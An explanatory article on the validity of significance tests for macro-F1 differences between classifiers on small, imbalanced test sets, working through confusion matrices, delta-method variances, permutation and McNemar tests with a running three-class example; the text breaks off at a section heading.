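# Are significance tests on macro-F1 differences valid for small, imbalanced test sets?

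## What does a significance test on a macro-F1 difference ask?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or X-ray images into diagnoses. Researchers score it on a test set, a collection of items whose true classes they already know. When some classes are much rarer than others, they often use macro F1, a score that gives every class the same weight however few items it has. If two classifiers score differently on the same test set, the gap may reflect a real difference between them or only which items happened to be in the test set. A significance test is a calculation meant to help tell these two cases apart.

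Two tests are common for macro-F1 differences. The paired permutation test randomly swaps the two systems' outputs, item by item, and checks how often this produces a gap as large as the observed one. The paired bootstrap resamples the test items with replacement and rescores both systems on each sample. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a comparison of language models on Reddit responses to misinformation, used 10,000 random permutations over 900 predictions. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), on text classification, used 10,000 bootstrap resamples to compare its method with the runner-up on six tasks. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.7 points of macro F1, and three of the six were significant at the 5% level.

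### From a confusion matrix to macro F1

A confusion matrix counts, for each true class, how often a system chose each label. Take a test set of 200 items, with 150 in class 1, 40 in class 2 and 10 in class 3, and two systems, A and B:

| True class | A says 1 | A says 2 | A says 3 | B says 1 | B says 2 | B says 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (150 items) | 138 | 9 | 3 | 135 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 (40 items) | 9 | 30 | 1 | 9 | 30 | 1 |
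| 3 (10 items) | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

A and B give the same label to 195 items and different labels to the other five, which are called discordant items. Of these five, B correctly labels two class-3 items that A labeled class 1, and mislabels three class-1 items as class 2.

For a given class, let TP be the number of correct predictions of that class, P the number of items the system put in it, and T the number truly in it. Precision, TP/P, is the share of predictions of the class that are right. Recall, TP/T, is the share of the class that the system finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2TP/(P+T). Class 3 has 10 items. System B puts 12 items in it and gets 8 right, so its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 16/22, or 0.727.

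Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the class F1 scores. System A has class F1 scores of 0.92, 0.75 and 0.60, for a macro F1 of 0.757. System B has 0.915, 0.723 and 0.727, for a macro F1 of 0.788. But A has the higher accuracy, or share of correct labels, at 0.870 compared with 0.865 for B. Most of the macro-F1 difference comes from two of the 200 items. The rise in class-3 F1 adds 0.042 to B's macro F1, while the small falls in the other two classes subtract 0.011.

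Micro F1 pools the counts over all classes before applying the formula. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that micro F1 equals accuracy if every item has exactly one true class and receives exactly one label. The equality fails for multi-label tasks, where an item can belong to several classes, but micro and macro F1 can differ even more there. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier with five categories, reports a test set in which 322 of 333 texts carry the label "crime". A dummy classifier that answers only "crime" every time scores 0.910 on micro F1. Its macro F1 is 0.197, because its F1 is 0.98 on crime and zero on the other four categories. People rightly use macro F1 on imbalanced data for this reason.

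### Two formulas with one name

The name "macro F1" is used for two different scores. One is the mean of the per-class F1 scores. The other is the harmonic mean of precision averaged over classes and recall averaged over classes. The overview *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) gives only the second definition. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) calls the first "averaged F1" and the second "F1 of averages".

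Opitz and Burst proved that the F1 of averages is never smaller than the mean of the class F1s, and that the two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class. System A predicts each class exactly as often as it occurs, so it scores 0.757 either way. System B scores 0.790 on the F1 of averages and 0.788 on the mean of the class F1s. The gap is trivial here, but in the worst case it approaches 0.5. Opitz and Burst give a two-class example in which a system finds all 100 items of one class but wrongly adds 10,000 items from the other. The first class has perfect recall and almost no precision, while the second has perfect precision and almost no recall. Both class F1s, and therefore their mean, are about 0.02, but the F1 of averages is 0.505 because mean precision and mean recall are both near one half.

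Opitz and Burst compared the F1 of averages with the mean of class scores on 1,000 random two-class datasets, split 95% to 5%, using a classifier that guesses uniformly at random. The two scores differed by 0.13 (root mean square), and their rank correlation was only 0.69. With better classifiers and milder imbalance, they still found gaps of up to two percentage points, as large as many of the improvements that researchers test for significance. The two scores can also rank systems differently. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, shifting predictions towards one class raises the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the mean of class scores from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend the mean of class scores, which is what "macro F1" means from here on.

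Readers often cannot tell which formula a paper used. Opitz reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One competing team reported that it had built and validated its system using one macro-F1 formula and then learned that the organisers scored with the other.

### The score and the quantity it estimates

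A score on a 200-item test set is useful mainly as an estimate of how the classifier would do on other data. Sebastiani's *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* defines precision as the probability that, if the classifier puts a random document in a category, the decision is correct. The ratio TP/P on a test set estimates that probability. Test-set recall and F1 are likewise estimates of population values. Population F1 is the score a fixed classifier would get on unlimited data from the same source as the test set, and population macro F1 is its mean over classes.

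Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, treat the test set as n independent draws. Each cell of the confusion matrix has a true probability, p(i,j), that the classifier gives a random item label i and the item belongs to class j. The observed counts therefore follow a multinomial distribution, which extends repeated coin tossing to more than two outcomes. The population macro-F1 is the macro-F1 formula applied to the true probabilities, and the test-set score is the same formula applied to the observed proportions.

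The "source" in this definition includes its mix of classes. Suppose class 1 were half as common and system A made errors at the same rates within each class. The number of class-1 items it mislabels as class 3 would fall from 3 to 1.5, and its class-3 F1 would rise from 0.60 to 0.65. Opitz notes that macro F1 weights classes equally, but each class's score still depends on how common the other classes are. A test on macro F1 therefore compares two systems for one class mix.

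### Null hypotheses, p-values and pairing

A null hypothesis is the claim a test is meant to discredit, usually that there is no difference. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, write it as δ(X) ≤ 0, where δ(X) is the new system's score minus the old one's on the dataset X. But the null has to concern the population difference, because their stated motive is that the better system "should also be better on future, currently unknown, datasets". The difference on X itself needs no test, since B's lead on the 200 items is 0.032, which is already above zero.

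The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, not the probability that the null is true. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, explains that researchers want the probability that the new technique is better given the results, but usually cannot get it and settle for a "proxy question" about how surprising the results would be if the techniques were no different. In *Baszta*, the column of bootstrap results labeled "P(ours not better)" gives the share of resamples in which the difference was zero or negative, though the label reads like the kind of probability Yeh says researchers usually cannot get.

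A researcher rejects the null when the p-value falls below a level chosen beforehand, usually 0.05. Rejecting a true null is a type I error, and a test at the 0.05 level is valid if this happens at most 5% of the time when the null is true. Power is the chance of rejecting when a real difference of a given size exists. A valid test can still be nearly useless if its power is so low that it almost never detects a real difference.

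A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a population quantity. A 95% interval procedure should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and the share it actually captures is its coverage. In an example with 100 items in three classes, the smallest with seven items, Takahashi and colleagues find an accuracy of 0.87 with an interval from 0.80 to 0.94, and a macro F1 of 0.69 with an interval from 0.56 to 0.82. The macro-F1 interval is nearly twice as wide because rare classes make the estimate noisier. For a difference between systems, the usual question is whether the interval includes zero. *Baszta* has a macro F1 of 0.712 against 0.782 for a rival classifier, Sójka, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.263 to +0.046, so *Baszta* could be much worse than Sójka or slightly better.

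Comparisons of this sort have a paired design, in which both systems label the same items. Their errors then tend to coincide, since a hard item is hard for both. Yeh gives the variance of a difference as

s_d² = s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two scores and r is the correlation between them. Yeh measured r for the recall of systems that find grammatical relations in text. Between two quite different techniques it was clearly positive in nine of ten comparisons, with a median of 0.38. Between variants of one technique it was positive in all 40. If r is 0.5 and a researcher assumes independence, the estimated standard deviation comes out 41% too large, and real differences go unnoticed. In one comparison of precision, a test that assumed independence put the p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, where a randomisation test without that assumption put it below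 0.04. So a comparison of A and B should use the fact that they agree on 195 items, and both the permutation test and the paired bootstrap do.

A significance test on a macro-F1 difference is used to judge whether the observed difference would be surprising if both classifiers had the same population macro F1. The classifiers are already trained and fixed, and the test set consists of independent random draws from one source.

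Treating each system as fixed leaves out the variation between training runs. The assumption also fits poorly when a model answers differently on a rerun, as in *From Confusion to Clarity*, where a second run moved scores by up to 1.8 points. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* pools predictions from five rounds of cross-validation, so each fine-tuned "system" there is five trained models. The assumption that test examples are independent is doubtful for much language data, as Dror and colleagues point out, because many test sentences come from the same article or author.

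### Equal macro F1 or interchangeable systems

The null hypothesis for a macro-F1 difference is that the two systems have equal macro F1. Many tests rest on a stricter null, that the two systems are interchangeable. In Yeh's randomisation test, for example, if the techniques "are not really different", any response from one could just as well have come from the other, so shuffling responses between them does not change the distribution of the score difference.

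Let π(y,a,b) be the probability that a random item has true class y, gets label a from system A and gets label b from system B. The systems are interchangeable ("exchangeable" in statistics) if π(y,a,b) = π(y,b,a) for every y, a and b. Interchangeable systems have identical population confusion matrices and therefore equal population macro F1, but systems with equal macro F1 need not be interchangeable.

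Two systems can have equal macro F1 without being interchangeable. Suppose A's population rates match its row of results above, and a third system, C, gets 92% of class 1, 71% of class 2 and 64% of class 3 right, while predicting each class as often as it occurs. C's class F1 scores are then 0.92, 0.71 and 0.64, and their mean is 0.757, the same as A's. But the two systems are not interchangeable, because C is better on class 3, worse on class 2, and slightly less accurate overall (0.864 against 0.870). Rejecting interchangeability for A and C would therefore be correct, but it would not show that their macro F1 differs.

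Statisticians have long known about this problem in simpler settings. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, consider households whose income or other outcome a researcher measures before and after a policy change. Randomly flipping the signs of the changes gives a test for an effect, and its type I error rate is exact if the changes are symmetric around zero. But the researcher probably wants to know whether the mean change is zero, which can be true without symmetry, for example if most households lose a little and a few gain a lot. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) warns that, for two independent samples, a permutation test of equal means or medians may not have its stated error rate even when the samples are large.

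*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) distinguishes the strong null hypothesis, that two groups have the same distribution, from the weak null, that they have the same parameter, such as the mean. It shows that a permutation test can fail for the weak null when two groups have equal means but unequal spreads. Shuffling pools the groups, so the shuffled differences can vary more or less than the real ones. In that example, the test fails only if the groups also differ in size. Two classifiers compared on one test set are scored on the same examples, so we need a separate argument for how far the warning applies to them.

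Even careful work on F1 can blur the two nulls. In *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026) state their null for two classifiers as equal F1, and note that many combinations of precision and recall yield the same F1. But they compute the p-value under a narrower hypothesis, that both classifiers have the same recall and the same precision. They set these shared values either to the averages of the observed values or to whichever pair makes the p-value largest. They also treat the two classifiers' predictions as independent, which Yeh's correlations make hard to accept for systems scored on the same items.

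The comparison of A and B depends on five discordant items. If the systems are interchangeable, each label on those items was equally likely to have come from either system, so B's two successes in class 3 could as easily have been A's. Equal macro F1 does not imply this. It means only that on unlimited data B's gains in some classes would cancel its losses in others, and it leaves open how often the two systems would disagree, and on which classes. A researcher who wants to claim that B has the higher macro F1 has to reject this weaker hypothesis.

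## Why can macro F1 not be tested like accuracy?

Accuracy is the mean of per-item scores, which are 1 if the system labels the item correctly and 0 otherwise. The accuracy difference between two systems is also a mean, taken over per-item differences of −1, 0 or 1. Means of many independent draws approximately follow a normal distribution (the central limit theorem) and their spread is easy to estimate, so simple tests exist for them.

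One of these is the proportion test, described in *Significance Tests for Bizarre Measures in 2-Class Classification Tasks* (Keller, Mariethoz and Bengio, 2004). It treats the accuracy difference as normally distributed with standard deviation √(2e(1−e)/n), where e is the two systems' average error rate and n is the number of items. The formula wrongly assumes that the systems' errors are independent. For A and B, it gives a standard deviation of 0.034, about seven times their accuracy difference of 0.005.

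McNemar's test drops the independence assumption by looking only at items that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, gives the statistic as

(|n₀₁ − n₁₀| − 1)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀)

where n₀₁ counts the items that only B gets right and n₁₀ those that only A gets right. If the two error rates are equal, the statistic approximately follows a standard reference distribution, the chi-squared with one degree of freedom. For A and B the counts are 2 and 3, so the statistic is zero. The approximation is poor with so few items, and *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to a binomial calculation below 20 of them. That calculation amounts to tossing five fair coins. Every possible result is at least as uneven as 3 to 2, so the p-value is 1.

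So nothing suggests that A and B differ in accuracy. But B's macro F1 is 0.032 higher, and McNemar's test doesn't test that difference. It gives the five items equal weight, although two of them produce all of B's gain. It also leaves out items that both systems get wrong in different ways, which can change macro F1. If A had put one of its misplaced class-3 items in class 2 instead of class 1, its accuracy would be the same but its macro F1 would be 0.2 points lower.

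### A ratio with a random denominator

In the F1 formula, 2TP/(P+T), T is the number of test items in the class and is the same for every system, but P is the number of items the system assigns to the class. The effect of one correct answer on F1 therefore depends on the system's other answers. If A and B both put the same 20 additional class-1 items in class 3, the five discordant items and the accuracy difference would not change, but B's lead in class-3 F1 would shrink from 0.127 to 0.081.

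For this reason Keller and colleagues conclude that an F1 difference cannot be written as a sum of independent contributions from the test items. They contrast it with a cost function from identity verification, which adds a weighted rate of rejected clients to a weighted rate of accepted impostors. That measure also treats the classes separately, but its denominators are the numbers of real clients and real impostors, which are the same for both systems, so Keller and colleagues could adapt the standard tests to it with simple algebra. The same would work for the mean of the class recalls, so the difficulty with F1 comes from P.

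### Approximating F1 by an average

There is a way to get most of the convenience of an average back. Take one class, and give each item three values that are either 1 or 0. *Predicted* is 1 if the system puts the item in the class, *true* is 1 if the item belongs there, and *correct* is 1 if both hold. Let F be the population F1 and F̂ the test-set F1. Then

F̂ − F = [2·mean(correct) − F·(mean(predicted) + mean(true))] / (mean(predicted) + mean(true))

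This is exact. The top line is now an average over items, and its population value is zero by the definition of F. Only the bottom line still varies from sample to sample. In a large test set it will be close to its population value s, the rate at which the system predicts the class plus the rate at which the class occurs. Putting s in its place gives

F̂ − F ≈ mean over items of [2·correct − F·(predicted + true)] / s

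Statisticians call this a first-order or delta-method approximation because it replaces a curved function of several averages with its tangent. Yuan and Jiang (2025) derive the same per-item term in *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining* by differentiating F1 with respect to the three rates. Their method covers any score that is a smooth function of those rates.

The term takes only three values. It is 2(1−F)/s for an item that the system correctly puts in the class, −F/s for an item that it wrongly puts there or wrongly leaves out, and 0 for all other items.

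The variance follows from how often each value occurs. Since F is twice the rate of correct items divided by s, correct items occur at the rate Fs/2, and the two kinds of error together at the rate s(1−F). The mean square of the top line is therefore

(Fs/2)·4(1−F)² + s(1−F)·F² = s·F(1−F)(2−F)

Dividing by s², and by n because F̂ averages over n items, gives F(1−F)(2−F)/(ns). The test-set estimate of ns is P+T, so

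Var(F̂) ≈ F(1−F)(2−F) / (P+T)

Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, derive the same variance formula in a different way. They consider only the items that belong to the class or that the system puts there, and treat the number of correct ones among them as a binomial count. F1 is an increasing function of the proportion correct, whose variance is well known. Their formula, F(1−F)(2−F)²/2ν, where ν is the number of such items, equals the one above because 2ν = (P+T)(2−F).

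The variance of accuracy is a(1−a)/n, where a is the accuracy and n is the size of the test set. The corresponding formula for F1 has P+T in place of n. Adding a thousand class-1 items that the system never confuses with class 3 would therefore make the estimate of accuracy more precise, but not the estimate of class 3's F1.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the rare class

The formula gives these values for system A:

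| Class | Test items | P+T | F1 | Standard error | Share of summed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 300 | 0.92 | 0.016 | 1% |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.054 | 15% |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.130 | 84% |

If the three per-class F1 scores varied independently, the variance of macro F1 would be one ninth of the sum of their variances. Its standard error would then be about 0.047, twice the 0.024 for A's accuracy. Class 3, with 5% of the items, would contribute about 84% of the variance.

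The effect of correcting a single item on macro F1 also depends on the item's class. Suppose A corrected one of the class-3 items that it labels as class 1. Its class-3 F1 would rise from 12/20 to 14/21 (0.600 to 0.667), and its class-1 F1 would rise by 0.003 because class 1 would have one fewer false positive. Macro F1 would gain 2.3 points. If A instead corrected a class-1 item that it labels as class 2, macro F1 would gain 0.4 points, most of it from class 2. Accuracy would rise by half a point either way. Correcting two of these class-3 items would therefore more than erase B's 3.2-point lead.

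The approximation is also least accurate for class 3, because it assumes that the denominator, P+T, hardly varies between test sets. This is reasonable for class 1, where P+T has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of about 11. For class 3, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is about 5.5, or over a quarter of the mean, so the figure of 0.130 is itself rough.

### Covariance between classes and between systems

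The class scores do not vary independently, however. When a system mistakes a class-1 item for class 2, the error lowers the F1 of both classes, so their scores tend to move together. The covariance of the scores of classes i and j is approximately

(items confused between i and j) · FᵢFⱼ / [(Pᵢ+Tᵢ)(Pⱼ+Tⱼ)]

which is never negative. Leaving these terms out therefore understates the standard error of macro F1 whenever a system makes any mistakes. For A they raise it from 0.047 to 0.051. They are also quite uneven. Because A confuses 18 items between classes 1 and 2, the F1 scores of those classes have a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation between classes 2 and 3 is only 0.08. With the covariances in the calculation, the 14 items that belong to class 3 or that A puts there account for 83% of the variance.

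Positive covariance between the two systems' scores lowers the variance of their difference, because Yeh's formula subtracts it. The simplest way to allow for this is to subtract each item's contribution to A's macro F1 from its contribution to B's, then find the variance of these differences. For A and B, the standard error of the difference is 0.031, compared with 0.068 if the systems were independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.80 between their scores, as one might expect from two systems that agree on 195 of 200 items.

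The lead of 0.032 is thus about one standard error, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.30 if the normal approximation holds. That assumption is doubtful here, because 78% of the variance comes from the two class-3 items that B gets right and A gets wrong. Another 16% comes from six class-3 items that both systems get right. Such items would cancel exactly in a comparison of accuracies, but they don't cancel here because each system's items are weighted by that system's own totals. A correct class-3 item adds 0.040 to A's class-3 F1 but only 0.025 to B's.

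### The methods of Takahashi and colleagues

In 2021, Takahashi and colleagues published the first variance formula for macro F1. They apply the delta method to the whole confusion matrix, and the formula includes both the class variances and the covariances between classes. The 95% confidence interval is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.66 to 0.86 for A.

To check the intervals they simulated a million test sets for each of several sizes and confusion matrices. In one scenario the three classes were equally common and the system had 80% precision and recall in all of them. In another, one class had 80% of the items and the other two had 10% each, with a recall of 80% on the common class and 40% on the rare ones. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value:

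| Test items | Average items per rare class | Accuracy, unequal classes | Macro F1, unequal classes | Macro F1, equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.921 | 0.790 | 0.901 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.941 | 0.864 | 0.935 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.938 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

With 25 items and unequal classes, the macro-F1 interval misses the true value 21% of the time instead of 5%. Much of the excess comes from classes whose estimated variance is zero. In that scenario, a random item has a 4% chance of being a correct prediction of a given rare class, so more than a third of 25-item test sets contain no such prediction, and the F1 of the class is zero. The variance formula has the class's F1 as a factor, so the estimated variance is zero too. The interval is then computed as if the class's score were known exactly, although the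 test set holds almost no information about that class. A perfect score of 1 has the same effect.

A third scenario kept the 80/10/10 split but gave the system a recall of 80% on the rare classes and 40% on the common one. Coverage was better, at 0.870 for 25 items and 0.918 for 50, which is close to what the other unequal scenario reached with 50 and 100 items. The expected number of correct predictions per rare class also matches, at two for the smaller test set in each scenario and four for the larger. This suggests that the number of correct predictions in the rarest class is a better guide than test set size to whether the interval can be trusted. Takahashi and colleagues describe coverage as close to 95% above 100 items, but their rarest class always had at least 10% of the items, while class 3 in the worked example has 5%.

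So the method requires independent items, and every class must have a reasonably stable P+T, some correct predictions and some errors. Takahashi and colleagues applied it to a published comparison of four systems that classify sleep stages, with about 59,000 items each. The best system had a macro F1 of 0.805, with an interval from 0.801 to 0.809, well above the runner-up's interval of 0.768 to 0.776. But the items were 30-second recordings of only 62 sleepers, and recordings of one person tend to resemble each other, so these intervals are probably too narrow.

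Lam and colleagues point out that an interval for a single class's F1 can run past 1 if it is centred on the observed score. If a system correctly finds nine of ten items in a class and wrongly adds one, its F1 is 0.90 and the interval reaches 1.04. They recommend using the Wilson method to build an interval for the underlying proportion, then converting the endpoints to F1. The Wilson method uses the variance at each candidate value rather than at the observed one. For A's class 3 this gives 0.35 to 0.81, compared with 0.35 to 0.85 for the simple interval. The Wilson interval always stays between 0 and 1 and never has zero width.

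Yuan and Jiang add a small amount to the variance, which is equivalent to adding random noise to the observed rates. The added amount shrinks toward zero as the test set grows, and it makes little difference in their example with 10,000 items. For A's class 3, it raises the standard error from 0.130 to 0.20 and widens the interval to 0.21–0.99. Readers may differ on whether this interval is a better answer or only shows that ten items are too few to give one.

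In 2023 Takahashi, Yamamoto and three others published a paired test for the difference between two F1 scores, either binary or macro. It divides the observed difference by a large-sample standard error. *Developing new statistical methods and designs for clinical research involving categorical variables* (Yamamoto, 2024), the final report on the grant that funded the work, notes that the standard error has to allow for the correlation between the two systems. It also reports that in many scenarios the confidence intervals come close to their stated coverage at 200 to 300 items, which is more cautious than the 2021 paper.

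Hsu and colleagues, whose own method assumes independent systems, simulated the 2023 test on two-class problems with its covariance term set to zero. The test kept its type I error rate under control but had poor power. With 250 items, 100 of them in the class of interest, and true F1 scores of 0.615 and 0.720, it detected the difference in 61% of runs, compared with 85% for a permutation test. With 50 items, 20 in the class of interest, it detected the difference in 8% of runs, compared with 25% for the permutation test.

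The missing covariance accounts for most of this. The variance formula includes variation in the number of class members from one test set to the next. Both systems are scored on the same class members, so this variation largely cancels out of the difference, and the covariance term removes it. In the 250-item case, the delta method gives a standard error of 0.048 without the covariance and 0.035 with it, and including it raises the expected power from about 59% to about 85%. Hsu and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to keep the covariance term, but not a reason to avoid the paired test. It also shows that a controlled error rate can come from an inflated standard error rather than a good approximation.

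### Treating the classes as the sample

As a shortcut, some researchers calculate the F1 of each class for both systems and run an ordinary paired test on the pairs, treating each class as one observation. Banerjee, Majumder and Mitra (2017) did this on several news collections in *Re-evaluating the need for Modelling Term-Dependence in Text Classification Problems*. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences, and cited a 1999 comparison of text classifiers by Yiming Yang and Xin Liu for the practice. Others use a t-test on the mean difference, or a sign test, which only counts the classes on which each system scores higher.

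A test of this kind generalises to new classes rather than new test items. Williams distinguishes fixed factors, whose particular values interest the experimenter, from random factors, whose values are drawn at random from a large set. When a researcher compares two trained classifiers on one task, the classifiers are fixed and the test items are random. The shortcut instead treats the classes as a random sample from a larger population, so its conclusion is about which system would do better on a new class. That might make sense for news topics, but not for a three-way choice between positive, negative and neutral, or for the five grades of a disease, where the test set already contains every class.

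In the running example, B's F1 minus A's is −0.005, −0.027 and +0.127 for the three classes. The sign test counts two classes in favour of A and one in favour of B, although A has the lower macro F1. The Wilcoxon test gives a tie, because the positive difference has rank 3 and the two negative ones have ranks 1 and 2, which also sum to 3. Only the t-test tests the mean of the differences, which is the macro-F1 difference. It gives a p-value of 0.58 and a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.24.

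With so few classes, the sign and Wilcoxon tests could not have come out significant. If one system scores higher on all k classes, the two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵏ, which is 0.25 for three classes and 0.0625 for five. Either test needs at least six classes to reach the 5% level. *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification* avoids the Wilcoxon test because five-fold cross-validation would have given only five pairs of scores. It uses McNemar's test for accuracy and a paired bootstrap over images for macro F1.

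A larger test set does not help the t-test over classes, because the calculation does not use the number of items. Suppose A and B were tested on 20,000 items and each kept the same error rates. The standard error of the macro-F1 difference would fall to 0.003, and B's lead would be ten standard errors, but the t-test over classes would still give 0.58. The test treats the real differences between classes (B is better on class 3 and worse on class 2) as noise, and these differences remain however much data is added.

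The t-test also assumes that the class differences are independent draws from one normal distribution. The standard errors of A's class scores differ by a factor of eight, so the least reliable class can dominate the result. The classes are also not independent. Sebastiani notes that splitting a task with many categories into separate yes-or-no problems requires the categories to be independent, which they cannot be when each item gets exactly one label. The three class-1 items that B wrongly assigns to class 2 lower its score in both classes, so the sign test counts the same mistakes twice in A's favor.

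When there are many classes, another problem is that a significance test over categories may not test the difference in F1 itself. On RCV1, a collection of Reuters news stories in 103 categories, Banerjee and colleagues report a micro F1 of 0.66 for a model that takes account of which words occur together, and 0.71 for a simpler naive Bayes classifier. Yet their Wilcoxon test over categories significantly favoured the first model on all four test sets. Large categories dominate micro F1, while the Wilcoxon test counts a category with a handful of stories as much as one with thousands. Macro F1 also weights categories equally, so it may well have agreed with the test, but the Wilcoxon test uses only the ranks of the differences, not their sizes. Keller and colleagues make a similar objection to the sign test, which may show which system is better in some sense, but whose result does not depend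 on the difference in F1.

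## What does the paired permutation test assume, and when does it mislead?

The paired permutation test needs no variance formula, and its sample is the test items rather than the classes. It recomputes macro F1 on every shuffle, so the random denominator isn't a problem. The test entered language processing through the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a series of evaluations in which competing systems extracted facts from news messages. *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems* (Chinchor, Hirschman and Lewis, 1993) took the method from a 1989 textbook by Eric Noreen and used it to compare 15 systems on recall and precision. *Statistical Significance of MUC-6 Results* (Chinchor, 1995) applied it to differences in F-measure, the general form of F1.

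For two classifiers and macro F1, the test goes as follows:

1. Compute both systems' macro F1 and note the absolute gap between them.
2. For each test item, toss a fair coin. On heads, swap the two systems' labels for that item. On tails, leave them alone.
3. Compute the macro F1 of the two mixed systems and the gap between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 S times, and count the shuffles, c, whose gap is at least as large as the one in step 1.
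5. Report the p-value (c + 1)/(S + 1).

A swap changes nothing on an item where the systems agree, so only the discordant items matter.

The 1s in step 5 count the observed arrangement, which could have arisen under the null hypothesis like any other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a language-model paper that uses a version of this test with 10,000 shuffles, notes that without the 1s the p-value could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that with the 1s included, the test keeps its error rate for any number of shuffles. Extra shuffles only make the p-value less noisy.

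Tossing one coin per item assumes that the items are independent, so the choice of item matters. In the MUC data, Chinchor and colleagues could have swapped at least 2,771 separate answers, at least 163 groups of answers, or 100 whole messages. They chose messages, which gave the fewest items and were the only option that did not depend on the systems. But some messages described the same event, and Chinchor and colleagues warned that this could make chance differences look significant.

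Yeh brought the test to a wider audience by showing how much less sensitive the alternatives are when they treat the systems as independent. In one precision comparison, a chi-squared test missed a difference that the permutation test detected. One method found 47 correct relations and 48 spurious ones, and the other found 25 and 14. Yeh also tested the F-scores of the same two methods, 47.5% and 35.2%. Of 1,048,576 shuffles, 14,794 gave the first method at least as large a lead, for a one-sided p-value of 0.014.

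Most of the loss comes from the correlation between systems. In 37 of Yeh's 40 comparisons of variants of one technique, the correlation was at least 0.5, and in 13 it was at least 0.8. At 0.8, which is about the correlation between the scores of systems A and B, a test that assumes independence overstates the standard deviation of the difference by a factor of 2.24. The permutation test doesn't need an estimate of the correlation, because it leaves the concordant items unchanged.

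### Computing the p-value exactly

With d discordant items there are 2ᵈ possible sets of swaps. Yeh tries them all when d is at most 20 and samples them at random when d is larger. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) gives a method for computing the exact p-value on much larger test sets.

Their algorithm is easiest to explain for accuracy. Each item adds a whole number to the difference in correct answers, and that number depends on whether the systems' outputs are swapped, which happens with probability one half. The algorithm goes through the items one at a time, updating a table of the probability of each running total. Many different sets of swaps lead to the same total, so the table stays small even though the number of sets doubles with every item. A faster version repeatedly splits the items into halves and combines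 the results with the fast Fourier transform. On simulated results for 10,000 sentences, it took about a tenth of a second, ten times faster than 20,000 random shuffles.

An F1 difference can be computed from a few sums over items, though it isn't itself such a sum. For a single F1 score, Zmigrod and colleagues keep a joint table of four totals, the correct and incorrect predictions of each system. The running time grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of items, which is 10¹⁶ for 10,000 items. Treating macro F1 over three classes the same way would require 12 totals. Much of this computation is avoidable because a swap only moves counts from one system to the other, so one system's totals determine the other's, and only items on which the systems disagree change any total. But for macro F1 on a large test set with many disagreements, random shuffles are still the practical choice.

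With 10,000 random shuffles, an estimated p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002, so sampling loses little accuracy. The exact algorithm removes this Monte Carlo error but tests the same null hypothesis, which may not be the one the researcher had in mind.

### The test on systems A and B

A and B have five discordant items, so the test can use all 32 possible sets of swaps instead of a random sample. Two of the items belong to class 3, and B classifies them correctly while A predicts class 1. The other three belong to class 1, and A classifies them correctly while B predicts class 2. The table gives the difference in macro F1 (B's side minus A's) for each combination of swaps, with the number of ways to get that combination in brackets.

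| Class-3 items swapped | No class-1 items swapped | One swapped | Two swapped | Three swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.032 (1) | +0.040 (3) | +0.049 (3) | +0.057 (1) |
| One | −0.013 (2) | −0.004 (6) | +0.004 (6) | +0.013 (2) |
| Both | −0.057 (1) | −0.049 (3) | −0.040 (3) | −0.032 (1) |

The top left cell is the observed result. The gap is at least that large in every cell of the top and bottom rows, which make up 16 of the 32 sets of swaps, so the p-value is 0.5. A one-sided test, which counts only gaps in B's favour, gives 0.25.

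This p-value is the probability that the two class-3 items end up on the same side, which is 0.5. The three class-1 items don't affect it, because swapping B's mistakes on them to A only widens B's lead.

The normal approximation in the previous section gave a p-value of about 0.30 for the same data. The spread is similar under both methods, with a standard deviation of 0.032 for the 32 differences and a delta-method standard error of 0.031. The p-values differ because the 32 differences are far from normally distributed. None has an absolute value between 0.013 and 0.032, and the observed difference is just above that gap.

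Chinchor and colleagues give an extreme case of the same effect. Two systems have identical precision on every message except one, where the second system gets everything wrong. Every shuffle assigns that bad result to one side or the other, so the gap always matches the observed 1.5 points in absolute size, and the p-value is 1.

### Why the test is exact for interchangeable systems

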